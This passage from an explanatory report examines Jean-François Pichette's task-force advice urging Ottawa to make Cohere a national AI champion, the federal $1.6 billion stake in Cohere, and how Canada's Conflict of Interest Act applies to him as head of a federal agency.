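- Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry group.

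The theme's title shows that the government already expected to have champions and was asking how to help them grow.

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, sat in the task force's group on safe AI and public trust. Cohere announced her hiring in August 2025, in the same statement as the funding round that Inovia co-led. Her written advice was much less specific to Cohere than Pichette's. According to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, she asked the government to support open-source technology, win over a sceptical public and develop "data trusts", which would give companies controlled access to private data. All of these could benefit Cohere's competitors as well as Cohere.

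Human rights and civil liberties groups protested the consultation in *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), an open letter to the ministers. Critics complained about the short timeline and the number of task force members from industry, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

### What Pichette recommended

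The government published the members' submissions in February 2026. Pichette's covered more than Cohere, and Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*, gave the fullest account of it. With BetaKit's summary and Hemmadi's later report on his appointment, it shows six main recommendations:

- **A champion.** Ottawa should declare Cohere the national champion for large language models and "fuel it with large-revenue contracts".
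- **Large contracts.** Cohere should get deals worth over $1 billion each, for work in the public service and in defence. Pichette suggested the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, and Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs many federal benefits.
- **Faster purchasing.** A department focused on AI should be able to make decisions more quickly and with less paperwork.
- **Canadian technology first.** The government should favour "Canadian built-tech" over American products.
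- **Pension money.** The eight largest pension funds should each have to put 1% of their assets for the next five years into a new venture capital fund for advanced technology. Eventually they should have to allocate 5% of their capital to national technology priorities and new industries.
- **Data centres.** Canada should aim to offer the world's cheapest safe data centres to countries that care about control over their AI and data.

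Just one of the contracts he had in mind would use up the 2026 budget's five years of funding for technology projects.

Pichette argued that other countries already help their AI companies win. He wrote that American investors had "overcapitalized" their companies to signal that they would outlast the competition, and then used contacts in Washington and big business to land key contracts. He wanted Canada to do the same.

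This has some logic, because a tax agency that builds its systems around one company's software needs that company to still be in business in ten years, and a government contract makes that more likely. But the same method can help a well-connected company beat a better one. Pichette's own advice was a mild example of what he described, since he was an investor using his access to government to seek contracts for a company his firm had backed.

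The pension proposal could have helped Inovia more broadly, because Inovia might have managed some of the new money or sold shares in its companies to whoever did. Canada's eight largest pension funds manage more than $2 trillion, so 1% would be over $20 billion. By comparison, investors put $3.1 billion of venture capital into Canadian AI in 2025, according to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

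### Did he disclose his interest in Cohere?

ISED's list of members describes Pichette only as "General Partner, Inovia Capital". It does not mention Cohere, anyone's investments or any rule about declaring them. Pineau's job title made her connection to Cohere obvious, but readers would have seen Pichette's only if they knew what Inovia owned.

Hemmadi and BetaKit both reported that Inovia had invested in Cohere, but neither said whether Pichette had mentioned the investment in his submission or whether the task force required him to.

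The government almost certainly knew about the connection, because the press had reported Inovia's investment and Pichette's board seat the month before Solomon named the task force. Any failure to disclose it would therefore have mattered more to the public than to ministers. It would have been easy to avoid with a sentence beside his recommendation saying that his firm owned part of Cohere and that he was a director.

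Many other members had business interests in the strategy. Louis Têtu, the executive chairman of the software company Coveo, recommended backing Canadian AI champions, and Coveo later signed a memorandum with Ottawa similar to Cohere's. People who build and finance AI companies could profit from the advice they give a government on AI. But Pichette's case was unusual because he named the company that should get the contracts. His submission came up again for that reason at the November 2026 hearing, when the Conservative MP Dan Mazier asked him about it.

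### Who else wanted national champions?

A national champion is a company that a government singles out for support so that it can compete abroad. In November 2026, finance minister François-Philippe Champagne made the usual argument for national champions, that "scale matters" in some strategic industries and the state has to help companies reach it. Nichols (2026), in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*, reported that Champagne counted Cohere among the potential global champions.

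The usual objection is that governments are bad at choosing the right company, as Soltys (2025) pointed out when ministers began talking about Cohere this way. Canada's best-known warning is Nortel, a telecommunications equipment maker that was once the country's most valuable company and went bankrupt in 2009. The Logic reported that one critic of the 2026 strategy cited Nortel and said success would depend on how the government selected its champions.

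Several task force members wanted Ottawa to concentrate its support on a few companies:

- Michael Serbinis, who runs the health technology company League, proposed designating a handful of "Canadian global champions" with guaranteed government contracts. A council that included business leaders would set the criteria, and the founders would even get Solomon's phone number.
- James Neufeld, who runs Samdesk, wanted a few AI companies to join a national defence industry and sell to NATO allies.
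- Têtu wanted Ottawa to back Canadian champions as they expanded at home and abroad.

Serbinis's plan had an important advantage over Pichette's, which started with Cohere. If the government set criteria before choosing companies, Cohere's competitors would have a chance to qualify and the government would have to explain its choice.

The press accounts do not mention any member objecting to Pichette's plan for Cohere, but the members wrote separate submissions and were not responding to his. Some favoured approaches that were less compatible with it. Adam Keating, head of the software company CoLab, wanted two federal lenders to stop backing startups directly and to invest only through top private funds, so that officials would not choose companies. He also wanted to attract all the major foreign AI companies to Canada. Marc Etienne Ouimette, a former policy executive at Amazon's cloud business,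 recommended spreading AI widely through the economy and warned against chasing "unattainable supremacy". Agrawal proposed that the government choose problems to solve, such as making medical referrals ten times faster, instead of choosing companies.

Pichette's advice on government purchasing had much broader support. Sennik wanted Ottawa to become a "strategic first customer" instead of giving out grants. Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, wanted federal rules to favour AI tools made and owned by Canadian companies. Sam Ramadori of LawZero, a non-profit AI lab, also put better purchasing ahead of new funding programs. He had run a startup that struggled to sell to Canadian customers.

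BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report* quotes Jaxson Khan, a former federal adviser who read all the members' submissions, as saying that "the diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not." The law professor Michael Geist made a similar point in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) and criticised the government's summary for hiding the disagreements. In particular, he said it ignored the argument that companies should compete for government business instead of relying on grants.

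ISED's list of the consultation's main themes includes a recommendation for better access to "procurement opportunities" but does not mention Cohere. Officials had used a Cohere model, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to help analyse the responses. The list shows no sign that the Cohere model was biased towards its maker.

### What had Ottawa already promised?

The federal government was supporting Cohere well before Pichette wrote his submission:

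- **March 2025.** ISED signed an agreement worth $240 million with Cohere to help it expand and to attract a data centre to Canada, according to the federal record, ISED's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*. The agreement began on 10 March, four days before Mark Carney became prime minister.
- **August 2025.** The government announced its memorandum of understanding with the company in Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).
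- **September 2025.** Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, told an AI conference in Montreal: "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion."

Joly spoke the same week Solomon named the task force, about a month before its deadline. Solomon was also repeating promises to buy Canadian AI for the public service and the military. According to Soltys, the federal government was already a Cohere customer.

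These dates rule out the submission as the origin of the champion policy, but Pichette or his colleagues at Inovia could have spoken to ministers before September. Cohere was also making its own case to officials. Its staff demonstrated North, its software for running AI agents, at a full-day workshop in the innovation department, according to documents obtained by The Logic. Ministers could easily have chosen Cohere on their own, since it was the only Canadian company of any size developing its own large language models for businesses.

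### How closely did Ottawa follow his advice?

The June 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, includes a page on Cohere and LawZero in "Scaling Canadian Champions", one of its six parts. The table compares Pichette's advice with federal policy since he gave it.

| Pichette's advice | What Ottawa has done | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Declare Cohere the national champion | Called Cohere "world-leading" in the strategy and promised to keep Canadian foundation models in the country, without naming a single champion | Joly's speech in September 2025 |
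| Give it contracts worth over $1 billion each | Promised to be an anchor customer for growing Canadian companies, and made small purchases from Cohere | Solomon's promises; Sennik's submission |
| Let an AI-focused department buy faster | Opened DTC, with faster purchasing as part of its job | The Liberals' proposal in the spring 2025 election |
| Favour Canadian technology | Applied its Buy Canadian policy to AI | Solomon's promises; Covent's submission |
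| Make pension funds invest in technology | Included no such requirement in the strategy's investment measures | – |
| Offer cheap, safe data centres | Promised a public supercomputer and support for large Canadian data centres | Several submissions on infrastructure |

Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, including large language models, that companies can adapt to many tasks. The government called them "strategic assets" in its strategy because it feared that foreign suppliers could use Canada's dependence as leverage, especially in government and defence.

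The government's promise to be an anchor customer comes closest to Pichette's advice on contracts. In the strategy, the government said its purchases would give growing companies the "revenue and validation" they need to sell abroad, much as Pichette wanted for Cohere. But it made the promise to Canadian companies in general, with no spending target or rules for choosing among them, so a modest contract with any of several firms would fulfil it.

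Ottawa's decision to buy shares in Cohere differs from what Pichette is reported to have advised. In October 2026, the government agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion, an amount similar to the contracts he proposed, but press accounts of his submission mention contracts, not federal share purchases. Serbinis proposed something closer to Ottawa's decision, a $5 billion sovereign wealth fund that would invest up to $500 million at a time in growing companies. In the strategy, the government said it would sometimes take stakes in promising AI firms, citing similar policies in France, Japan and the United States.

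The government also devoted a page of the strategy to a US$100 million fund that Inovia, Pichette's firm, launched in January 2026 with Mila, the Montreal AI institute, to invest in companies coming out of university research. The page was good publicity for Inovia, but it includes no promise of federal money for the fund.

### Can any of this be traced to him?

The government has credited the task force as a whole. Solomon told a Commons committee that its work "is informing a refresh" of the strategy, according to openparliament.ca. In his introduction to the strategy, he said it reflected the views of those consulted, including the task force and more than 11,000 members of the public. He did not credit Pichette individually or say which measures came from which submission.

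Ottawa's actions matched his advice in several areas, but the public evidence doesn't show that he caused any of them. Ministers had already chosen Cohere, other members gave similar advice on purchasing, and Ottawa did not adopt his most distinctive proposals: a single declared champion, billion-dollar contracts and compulsory pension investment. His submission probably gave ministers a respected investor's support for something they already wanted to do. Records of his meetings with ministers, or drafts of the strategy that cite his submission, could show that he had more influence.

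His appointment may advance his ideas more than his submission did. He now runs an agency whose job includes speeding up purchasing and supporting Canadian technology, both of which he recommended as an investor. He has promised to stay out of decisions on Cohere, but rules that help all Canadian AI companies would help Cohere too.

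## Why did Ottawa buy a stake in Cohere, and what do critics dispute?

On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Carney announced that the federal government would buy up to $1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. Ministers say the investment will help keep a leading AI developer in Canada and give taxpayers a share of its growth. Critics ask why a company that was attracting billions from private investors needed public money, and why the government won't publish the terms. Pichette knew about the talks, but there is no public evidence that he had a part in the government's decision.

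### The deal

Carney announced the investment at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union (Rieger, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). Riehl (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, said the purchase was probably the largest federal investment ever in the shares of a single private technology company.

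The federal money is part of a financing round in which Cohere hopes to raise $7 billion. The German retailer Schwarz Group leads the round, and a lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms that the others accept. Ottawa's maximum investment is nearly twice Schwarz's commitment of about $840 million and almost a quarter of the target.

The Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV) negotiated for the government, according to McIntyre. CDEV is a state-owned company that manages commercial investments for Ottawa. It took charge of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, for example, when the government bought it in 2018. CDEV answers to the finance minister, not to the minister in charge of DTC.

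Cohere has not published how much of the round it has closed, but its chief financial officer said "most of it", which implies more than $3.5 billion. That figure probably refers to what investors have promised, because Ottawa will pay in stages. The government called its investment "planned" and does not appear to have said whether it has made the first payment, so taxpayers may not own any shares yet.

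### How much of Cohere will Ottawa own?

Neither the government nor Cohere has published the size of the federal stake. The size depends on whether Cohere's $35.7 billion valuation includes the money from the new round.

| Assumption | Calculation | Federal share |
|---|---|---|
| The valuation includes the new $7 billion | $1.6 billion ÷ $35.7 billion | About 4.5% |
| The valuation excludes it | $1.6 billion ÷ $42.7 billion | About 3.7% |

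The higher estimate is much more likely, because the Bloomberg valuation that Dina cited excludes the money from the new round and matches Cohere's figure once the full round is added. Neither estimate counts the shares that the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada bought in 2025.

Paying in stages could change the size of Ottawa's stake. If Ottawa pays half now and half after Cohere's share price has doubled, it will end up with about 3.4% if it pays the new price for the second half. If the agreement fixes the October price for every payment, Ottawa will still get 4.5%, buying the later shares at half their market price. But if Cohere's value fell, a fixed price would make taxpayers overpay unless Ottawa could refuse to buy.

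With less than 5% of the votes, Ottawa could not block a decision it disliked unless the agreement gave it additional rights, such as a board seat or a veto over moving the company abroad. Governments sometimes ask for a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over a few major decisions. Nobody has said publicly whether Ottawa has any of these rights. Riehl reported that venture capitalists were also asking about them.

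### What did Cohere promise in return?

The Prime Minister of Canada's release lists five commitments. Each leaves something important open.

| Cohere's commitment | What the government has not explained |
|---|---|
| Keep its Canadian incorporation and Canadian headquarters | What happens if a foreign company buys Cohere |
| Create at least 1,000 high-paying technical jobs in Canada by 2030 | Whether job cuts elsewhere in the company count against the total |
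| Commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030 | Whether Canadian companies must build or run it |
| Invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates | How much money or how many places |
| Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body | What the work involves |

The headquarters promise may be weaker than it sounds. Soltys (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that Cohere will have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin after its merger with Aleph Alpha. The published wording would allow Cohere to move senior jobs to Berlin while keeping a Canadian headquarters, though there is no sign that it plans to.

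Some press reports, such as MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026), gave much larger figures than the government's release. Trinh described the $4 billion as Cohere's plan for research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. The extra 500 jobs may include non-technical ones. The government listed only the smaller figures as part of its investment, so Ottawa can most plausibly enforce those.

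Cohere would probably have spent heavily on computing even if it hadn't promised to, since it needs computing to develop more advanced models. The commitment therefore matters mostly because it requires Cohere to spend the money in Canada. The $1.7 billion commitment is only slightly more than the maximum federal investment.

The government has published only one way of holding Cohere to its commitments. It will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress, including on jobs and investment. Withholding a payment could be a strong penalty, but the government has not said which missed targets would allow it to do so. It also has not announced any fine or any right to sell its shares back to Cohere.

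This pressure would also end with the last payment. If Ottawa pays in full by 2028, for example, it will have nothing left to withhold when the jobs and infrastructure deadlines arrive in 2030. Withholding an earlier payment could also hurt the government, because a cash shortage at Cohere would reduce the value of the shares Ottawa had already bought.

### The earlier $240 million

Ottawa had previously funded Cohere without buying shares. In December 2024 it announced $240 million for the company's computing capacity, as part of a program to give Canadian AI developers access to data centres in Canada. The agreement took effect the following March.

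The Conservative MP Michael Cooper later questioned Solomon, the AI minister, about it at the Commons ethics committee. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Cooper said that Cohere had handed the full amount to CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, to build and operate the data centre. He asked whether the government had known this would happen. Solomon did not answer yes or no, but he did not dispute Cooper's account of where the money went.

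Cooper also asked why Ottawa had not required a Canadian builder, such as eStruxture, which he said had built 14 data centres. Solomon replied that the data centre was in Canada and that the government had invested in a company with Canadian jobs, headquarters and intellectual property. He added that it was not his place to tell chief executives how to build a business.

Cooper called the payment a "handout" to an American company. That overstates his case, because Cohere got computing capacity in return and would have had to pay any builder. But he had a good point about control, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. A data centre in Canada with an American operator therefore gives Canadians less protection than they might expect from its location. The new $1.7 billion commitment, as published, would allow the same arrangement.

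### Why did the government want shares?

Ministers mainly argue that Canada needs its own AI supplier, that companies need reasons to stay, and that taxpayers should share in the profits.

Prime Minister Carney said in a release that Canada cannot be truly sovereign unless it can build, adopt and govern AI "on our own terms". He argued that a larger Cohere could develop better models and so give Canadian governments and businesses more control over sensitive data. Trinh reported that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said Canada now had the largest AI company outside the United States and China.

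Solomon has put more emphasis on keeping companies in Canada. In an interview about the deal, he said it was his job to give AI companies reasons not to leave (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). Soltys mentioned the AI chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent as examples of the losses Ottawa wants to avoid. Solomon's concern is reasonable, but the government has given no evidence that Cohere was thinking of leaving.

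Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne has treated the purchase as a model for others. He called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do" and said he expected the state to be more involved in strategic industries, Nichols reported. The government plans to buy stakes in smaller companies through its Canadian Tech Growth Fund, about a third the size of the Cohere investment. It is also setting up a $25 billion sovereign wealth fund to invest in Canadian projects and companies.

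Buying shares has a clear advantage over giving a grant like the $240 million. If Cohere's value doubles, Ottawa's $1.6 billion investment will be worth about $3.2 billion, less any dilution from later share issues. If Cohere fails, taxpayers could lose the full amount, as they would with a grant.

The aims of profit and sovereignty can also conflict. Ottawa will make money only if it sells its shares for more than it paid, or if Cohere starts paying dividends, which young technology companies rarely do. The most profitable outcome might be a takeover by an American technology giant, which Solomon wants to prevent. The government hasn't said which aim would take priority.

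### Did Cohere need public money?

Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP from Ontario, welcomed Cohere's growth but questioned why Ottawa had to own shares in it. He told McIntyre that if the terms were good enough for investors, they should have attracted enough private money. He pointed out that Canada has very large pension plans and plenty of investors interested in technology, and asked, "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?"

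His question is hard for the government to answer because it called the investment commercial. If the shares were a good buy at a $35.7 billion valuation, private investors had every reason to buy them. If they were not, Ottawa was paying for something other than a financial return and should be able to explain what.

The known details of the round give Chambers some support. According to Rieger, the Globe and Mail reported in September that Cohere was in talks to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion from Ottawa and existing investors. By late October the target was about US$5 billion. The two figures may not cover the same investors, but a growing round does not suggest that Cohere lacked offers. It could still have raised up to $5.4 billion without Ottawa if the other investors had stayed.

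Some private investors may have joined, or offered more, because Ottawa was investing. A government's commitment can reassure them that a company will survive and win public contracts. Only the investors and Cohere know how much difference this made.

The government can also argue that private investors had no reason to ask for the commitments Ottawa wanted. A German retailer and an American chipmaker gain nothing from a promise to create jobs in Canada. If Ottawa paid the same price as they did and also got the five commitments, it got a better deal. But Cohere may have wanted something in exchange, such as weaker voting rights for the government, and the commitments are only worth paying for if they change what Cohere does.

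Other critics have objected to the policy behind the deal. Riehl reported that technology executives and nationalists celebrated the investment, but that some policy experts doubted governments should pick winners or risk so much on one company. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, argued that the deal undermined the case for strategic public investment, according to Nichols.

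### What has the government kept secret?

Conservative critic Leslyn Lewis asked on X how much of Cohere Canadians would own and what say they would have in its direction. She also asked whether the company had guaranteed to keep its technology and operations in Canada, and what would happen if someone bought it or it broke its promises. CDEV declined to disclose the terms to McIntyre.

Some secrecy is defensible. Private companies rarely publish their agreements with shareholders. Ottawa will also negotiate more of these deals, and founders who could read Cohere's terms would start by asking for the same. Cohere may also have told CDEV about its costs and customers in confidence.

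However, the government could answer most of Lewis's questions without revealing any of that. The size of the stake, the existence of a board seat and the penalties for missing a target are not trade secrets, and Cohere's rivals would gain very little from knowing them. Ottawa has already published the targets, but voters will find it hard to judge Cohere's promises without knowing the penalties for missing them.

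Regardless of the agreement, Ottawa can review foreign takeovers of Canadian companies under the Investment Canada Act and block those that threaten national security. That power partly answers Lewis's question about a sale, but it also weakens the case for the stake, because the government has it without owning any shares.

Chambers told McIntyre that he could not say whether taxpayers had got a good deal without more information. This seems the right position for anyone outside the negotiations. Disclosure was still an open question on 23 November, when Soltys published his interview with Solomon and listed among its main topics how much Canadians could expect to know.

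### Can Ottawa be owner, funder, customer and regulator?

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group with roots in the technology industry, said that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". Soltys raised Hargreaves's objection with Solomon in the same interview. The objection applies whether or not Pichette has a conflict, because the government would have these roles no matter who headed DTC.

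The most immediate problem is that Ottawa wants a low price as Cohere's customer but wants the company to earn more as its shareholder. Normally the customer's interest should easily outweigh the shareholder's, because Ottawa owns only 4.5% of Cohere. If DTC overpays by $10 million, Ottawa's share of the extra money is only $450,000.

But investors often value fast-growing companies at many times their yearly revenue, which can reverse the result on paper. Suppose they value Cohere at 40 times its revenue (an invented figure) and DTC overpays by $10 million a year. The extra revenue adds $400 million to Cohere's value, and Ottawa's shares gain $18 million. That gain comes once and disappears if investors decide the contract was a favour, while the government pays the extra $10 million every year. The trade would be bad for taxpayers, but it could tempt a minister who wants to show that the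 investment is succeeding.

Regulation creates a similar problem. Strict rules on AI safety or privacy could raise Cohere's costs and lower the value of the government's shares, and mild ones could do the opposite. Solomon publicly defends the investment and leads the government's work on AI policy. Cohere's competitors may suspect that the share price influences his decisions, even if it doesn't.

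Funding and owning part of a company can also make it hard for a government to stop investing. If Cohere runs short of money in 2029, ministers will have to choose between investing more and publicly writing off $1.6 billion. Governments often choose to invest more, because a write-off would embarrass them immediately, while the cost of another rescue might not become clear for years.

The government has separated some of these jobs. CDEV negotiated the investment, DTC buys technology, and the Privacy Commissioner, who enforces federal privacy law, is independent of ministers. If CDEV manages the shares by commercial standards and never discusses them with DTC, DTC's buyers will have less reason to think about the shares. But CDEV and DTC both answer to ministers in the same cabinet, and those ministers have said publicly that they want Cohere to succeed. Carney said its success was "in all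 our interests".

Separation would work better with published rules. The government could announce that DTC's buyers must ignore the federal stake when they compare bids, and report its spending on Cohere every year. Competitors could then check whether Cohere's share of federal business had jumped since October 2026.

### What connects Pichette to the deal?

Pichette was on Cohere's board in the summer of 2026 and told MPs he knew then about its talks with the government. The Globe and Mail made the talks public in September, so his advantage over newspaper readers was that he knew earlier and probably in more detail.

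As a director, he was on the seller's side. If the board discussed the lowest price or the strictest conditions that Cohere would accept, he still knew them when he joined the government on 3 September. CDEV would have found that information very useful, and Cohere would have wanted him to keep it confidential. Nobody has reported that he shared it. The deal was announced eight weeks after he joined, so he was a federal official for at least the last part of the process.

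Inovia's part in the round, Pichette's remaining interest in the firm and his 2025 advice to Ottawa gave him reasons to welcome the investment, but they do not show that he had any say in it. Press reports of the hearing do not describe him taking part in the government's decision, and CDEV reports to a different minister.

His agency could still become involved through the terms of the deal. All five published commitments are promises by Cohere to the government. If Ottawa also promised to buy Cohere's software, as an investor that wants a company to grow might, DTC would probably have to do the buying.

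## What does Canadian conflict-of-interest law require of him?

The Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest Act* (2006) allows Pichette to run DTC even if part of his wealth depends on Cohere. But he must tell the Ethics Commissioner what he owns, sell certain kinds of assets or put them in a blind trust, and stay out of decisions that could make him richer. The Act's latest amendments took effect in August 2024, according to the January 2026 edition. The main conflict rules had the same wording in the online version of August 2026.

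If his appointment took effect on 3 September, the day of the announcement, his report to the Commissioner was due by 2 November. He has until 1 January 2027 to sell the assets or put them in a trust, so he was not late when he told MPs on 19 November that his trust was unfinished.

### Does the Act apply to him?

The strictest rules apply to "reporting public office holders". Under section 2, these include ministers, most of their staff, and anyone the Governor in Council (in practice, the cabinet) appoints to a full-time position. Heads of federal agencies are usually appointed this way. The Prime Minister's announcement named Pichette chief executive but did not give the legal form of his appointment, its start date or whether it is full-time. The order in council, the cabinet's formal decision, should settle these points.

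He is almost certainly a reporting public office holder. Running an agency of this size is a full-time job, and he told MPs that he was working with the Commissioner and setting up a blind trust, as a reporting public office holder would. If he were an ordinary public servant, the Treasury Board's conflict-of-interest directive would apply instead. Guy Giorno, a lawyer and former chief of staff to Prime Minister Stephen Harper, told the Commons ethics committee that he considers the directive's definition of a conflict inferior to the Act's (*Review of the Conflict of Interest Act*, 2026).

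Pichette's $1 salary makes no difference if the job is full-time, because the definition sets no minimum pay. A part-time appointee belongs to the group only if he receives "an annual salary and benefits", and lawyers could argue about whether $1 and a stipend meet that test.

The Act's conflict rules apply to people in office. They probably did not cover Pichette's advice to the AI task force in 2025, or his time as a Cohere director while the company was negotiating with Ottawa.

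### What counts as a conflict of interest?

Under section 4, an office holder is in a conflict when he exercises an official power that gives him an opportunity to further his own private interests or those of his relatives or friends, or to improperly further anyone else's. Nobody has to prove that he made money or meant to. If Pichette is entitled to profits from a fund that owns Cohere shares, approving a Cohere contract would put him in a conflict, even if it was the best deal available.

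Under this definition, owning the investment creates a conflict only if he also uses his office. However, section 5 requires him to arrange his private affairs so that conflicts do not arise.

Selling everything might not free him to deal with Cohere, because of the words "or friends". If he is friends with Cohere's founders or his former partners at Inovia, a decision that could enrich them would still be a conflict. The Act does not define a friend, so the Commissioner would have to decide whether a business relationship was close enough to count as friendship.

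Section 2 does not fully define a private interest either. It only lists exclusions, and the important ones here are decisions "of general application" and decisions that affect the office holder as one of a broad class of people. The Commissioner would judge each case on its facts, but the wording suggests these answers for Pichette, assuming that he still has a share of Inovia's funds:

| Decision at DTC | Would he be in a conflict? |
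|---|---|
| Buying Cohere's software | Yes |
| Choosing between Cohere and another bidder | Yes, because he could choose Cohere |
| Telling departments to favour Canadian technology | Probably not, because the rule would help a broad class of companies |
| Requiring a Canadian-built language model for tax files | Unclear, because the rule is general but Cohere would gain most |

Duff Conacher, co-founder of the campaign group Democracy Watch, told the ethics committee that 99% of decisions by the prime minister, ministers and senior officials count as general, so the Act covers only the other 1%. He did not base the figure on a count of decisions, but the exclusion covers a lot of government work.

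The usual defence of the exclusion is that politicians could hardly vote on anything without it. Scott Thurlow, a lawyer, gave the example of an MP with a $1 billion fund voting on capital gains tax. The MP would benefit enormously, but Thurlow doubted anyone could draw a better line, because so many laws affect MPs' finances. Andrew Stark, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, said the idea came from the United States, where it was meant for legislators, and questioned whether it should apply to cabinet.

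This defence is weaker for Pichette because he does not vote on taxes or budgets, and someone else could write a rule on Canadian-built language models. But if he had to avoid every rule that might help Canadian AI companies, he could not do much of his job.

The committee recommended narrowing the exclusion only for the prime minister, ministers and parliamentary secretaries, so the change would not apply to Pichette even if Parliament adopted it.

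Commissioner Konrad von Finckenstein and the committee also want to add apparent conflicts to the Act, which does not mention them, and this could affect Pichette. Under the Commissioner's definition, an apparent conflict exists if a reasonably well-informed person could properly believe that a private interest "must have" affected the office holder's ability to do his job. Michael Wernick, a former head of the public service, warned that such perceptions can be highly subjective. The change would still not cover Pichette's opinion that Cohere deserves federal contracts, because an opinion is not a private interest.

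### What is he forbidden to do?

The main prohibitions for someone in his position are:

- **Section 6:** making or taking part in a decision when he knows, or reasonably should know, that he would be in a conflict.
- **Section 7:** giving a person or organization preferential treatment because of who represents it.
- **Section 8:** using non-public information from his job to further his private interests.
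- **Section 9:** using his position to influence someone else's decision for the same purpose.
- **Section 15:** holding another job, sitting on a company's board or being an active partner in a partnership, with some exceptions.

The words "reasonably should know" matter because Pichette told MPs he had no idea whether Inovia was still invested in Cohere. That would be a poor excuse if he made a decision about a Cohere contract, because Cohere had publicly named Inovia as an investor three weeks before he spoke to the MPs.

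The ban on preferential treatment is much narrower than it sounds. It would stop Pichette from giving Cohere an early meeting because a former Inovia colleague asked on its behalf, but not from favouring Cohere because he thinks it is the best Canadian company.

Section 8 covers what he learns in government, so he could not use advance knowledge of a large federal order to decide when to sell an investment. It does not cover secrets he learned as a Cohere director, though he may still have a duty to the company to keep them.

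Section 9 applies even though he has left decisions on Cohere to DTC's chief operating officer. If he tried to raise the value of his investments by pressing that officer to choose Cohere, he would break the law even if he signed nothing. His motive would be hard to prove, but joining the discussion at all could breach his duty to recuse himself.

Section 15 required Pichette to leave Cohere's board and his partnership at Inovia to take the job, so his departures are little evidence of how careful he is. The section bans being an "active" partner but permits passive ownership, which may be why he described himself to MPs as a "passive shareholder".

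Section 21 requires him to recuse himself from any discussion, decision, debate or vote on a matter that would put him in a conflict. This duty began with his appointment, so it applied while he had no trust in place. If he still has a share of the Inovia funds that invested in Hopper and Wealthsimple, he must also stay out of any DTC business with those companies.

### What must he report, and when?

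These dates assume that his appointment took effect on 3 September.

| Deadline | What he must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | Give the Commissioner a confidential report | 22 |
| 30 days after a material change in his affairs | Report the change to the Commissioner | 22 |
| 60 days after each recusal | Declare it publicly | 25 |
| 1 January 2027 | Sell his controlled assets or put them in a blind trust | 27 |
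| 1 January 2027 | Publicly declare assets that are neither controlled nor exempt | 25 |
| 1 January 2027 | Sign a summary statement for publication | 26 |

The confidential report must describe all his assets and debts and estimate their value. It must also cover his income for the previous year, any income he is entitled to in the next year, and his jobs and directorships over the previous two years. If a private company or partnership he partly owns is due to benefit from a federal contract in the next year, the report must describe that benefit.

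MPs asked Pichette about his Inovia investments 17 days after his report to the Commissioner was due. If he filed it on time, the Commissioner already had a list of these investments with estimated values. McIntyre reported that Pichette told MPs he could not see into them. However, he had to know which funds he had a share of to complete the report.

According to openparliament.ca, an official told MPs that an adviser in the Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner reviews each report and works out what the person has to do. The office then reviews the report and the safeguards every year.

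The public sees much less. The Commissioner's public registry includes declarations of recusal, declarations of certain assets, and the summary statements. If Pichette recused himself from a Cohere matter on the day of the hearing, he would have until 18 January to declare it. The Commissioner must leave out details that could harm commercial interests or someone's privacy, so the published declaration might contain few details about a proposed contract.

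### Does he have to give up his Inovia investments?

That depends on how the Commissioner classifies them. The Act divides assets into three groups:

- He must sell controlled assets or put them in a blind trust. Section 20 defines them as assets whose value government decisions could affect, directly or indirectly, and gives examples such as publicly traded shares and stock options.
- He can keep exempt assets without declaring them publicly. These include his home, his cash and money that a former employer or partner owes him.
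- He can normally keep anything else, but must declare it publicly. The Commissioner's office calls these declarable assets.

The Act does not mention venture capital funds, and its definition of controlled assets could be read to include or exclude them. Read literally, it covers a fund that owns Cohere shares, because a large federal contract could make those shares more valuable. But the same reasoning would make nearly every private business a controlled asset. The Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner (2011) took a narrower view, advising that anything traded on a stock exchange or over the counter is controlled, and Cohere's shares are not publicly traded.

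Newer guidance in the Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Categories of Assets* treats shares in a private company as controlled if the company itself holds controlled assets, and as declarable if it does not. Applying the same test to his possible Inovia interests gives these results:

| What he may have | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Shares in Inovia's management firm | Declarable, unless the firm holds controlled assets |
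| A share of a fund that owns only private companies' shares | Probably declarable |
| A share of a fund that also owns publicly traded shares or stock options | Probably controlled |
| Carried interest | Unclear |
| Cohere stock options from his time as a director | Controlled |

Carried interest is hard to classify because it could resemble money that a former partner owes Pichette, which is an exempt asset, or a right like a stock option, which is a controlled asset. If the Commissioner treats it as exempt, the public might never learn that he has it, although he would still have to include it in his confidential report.

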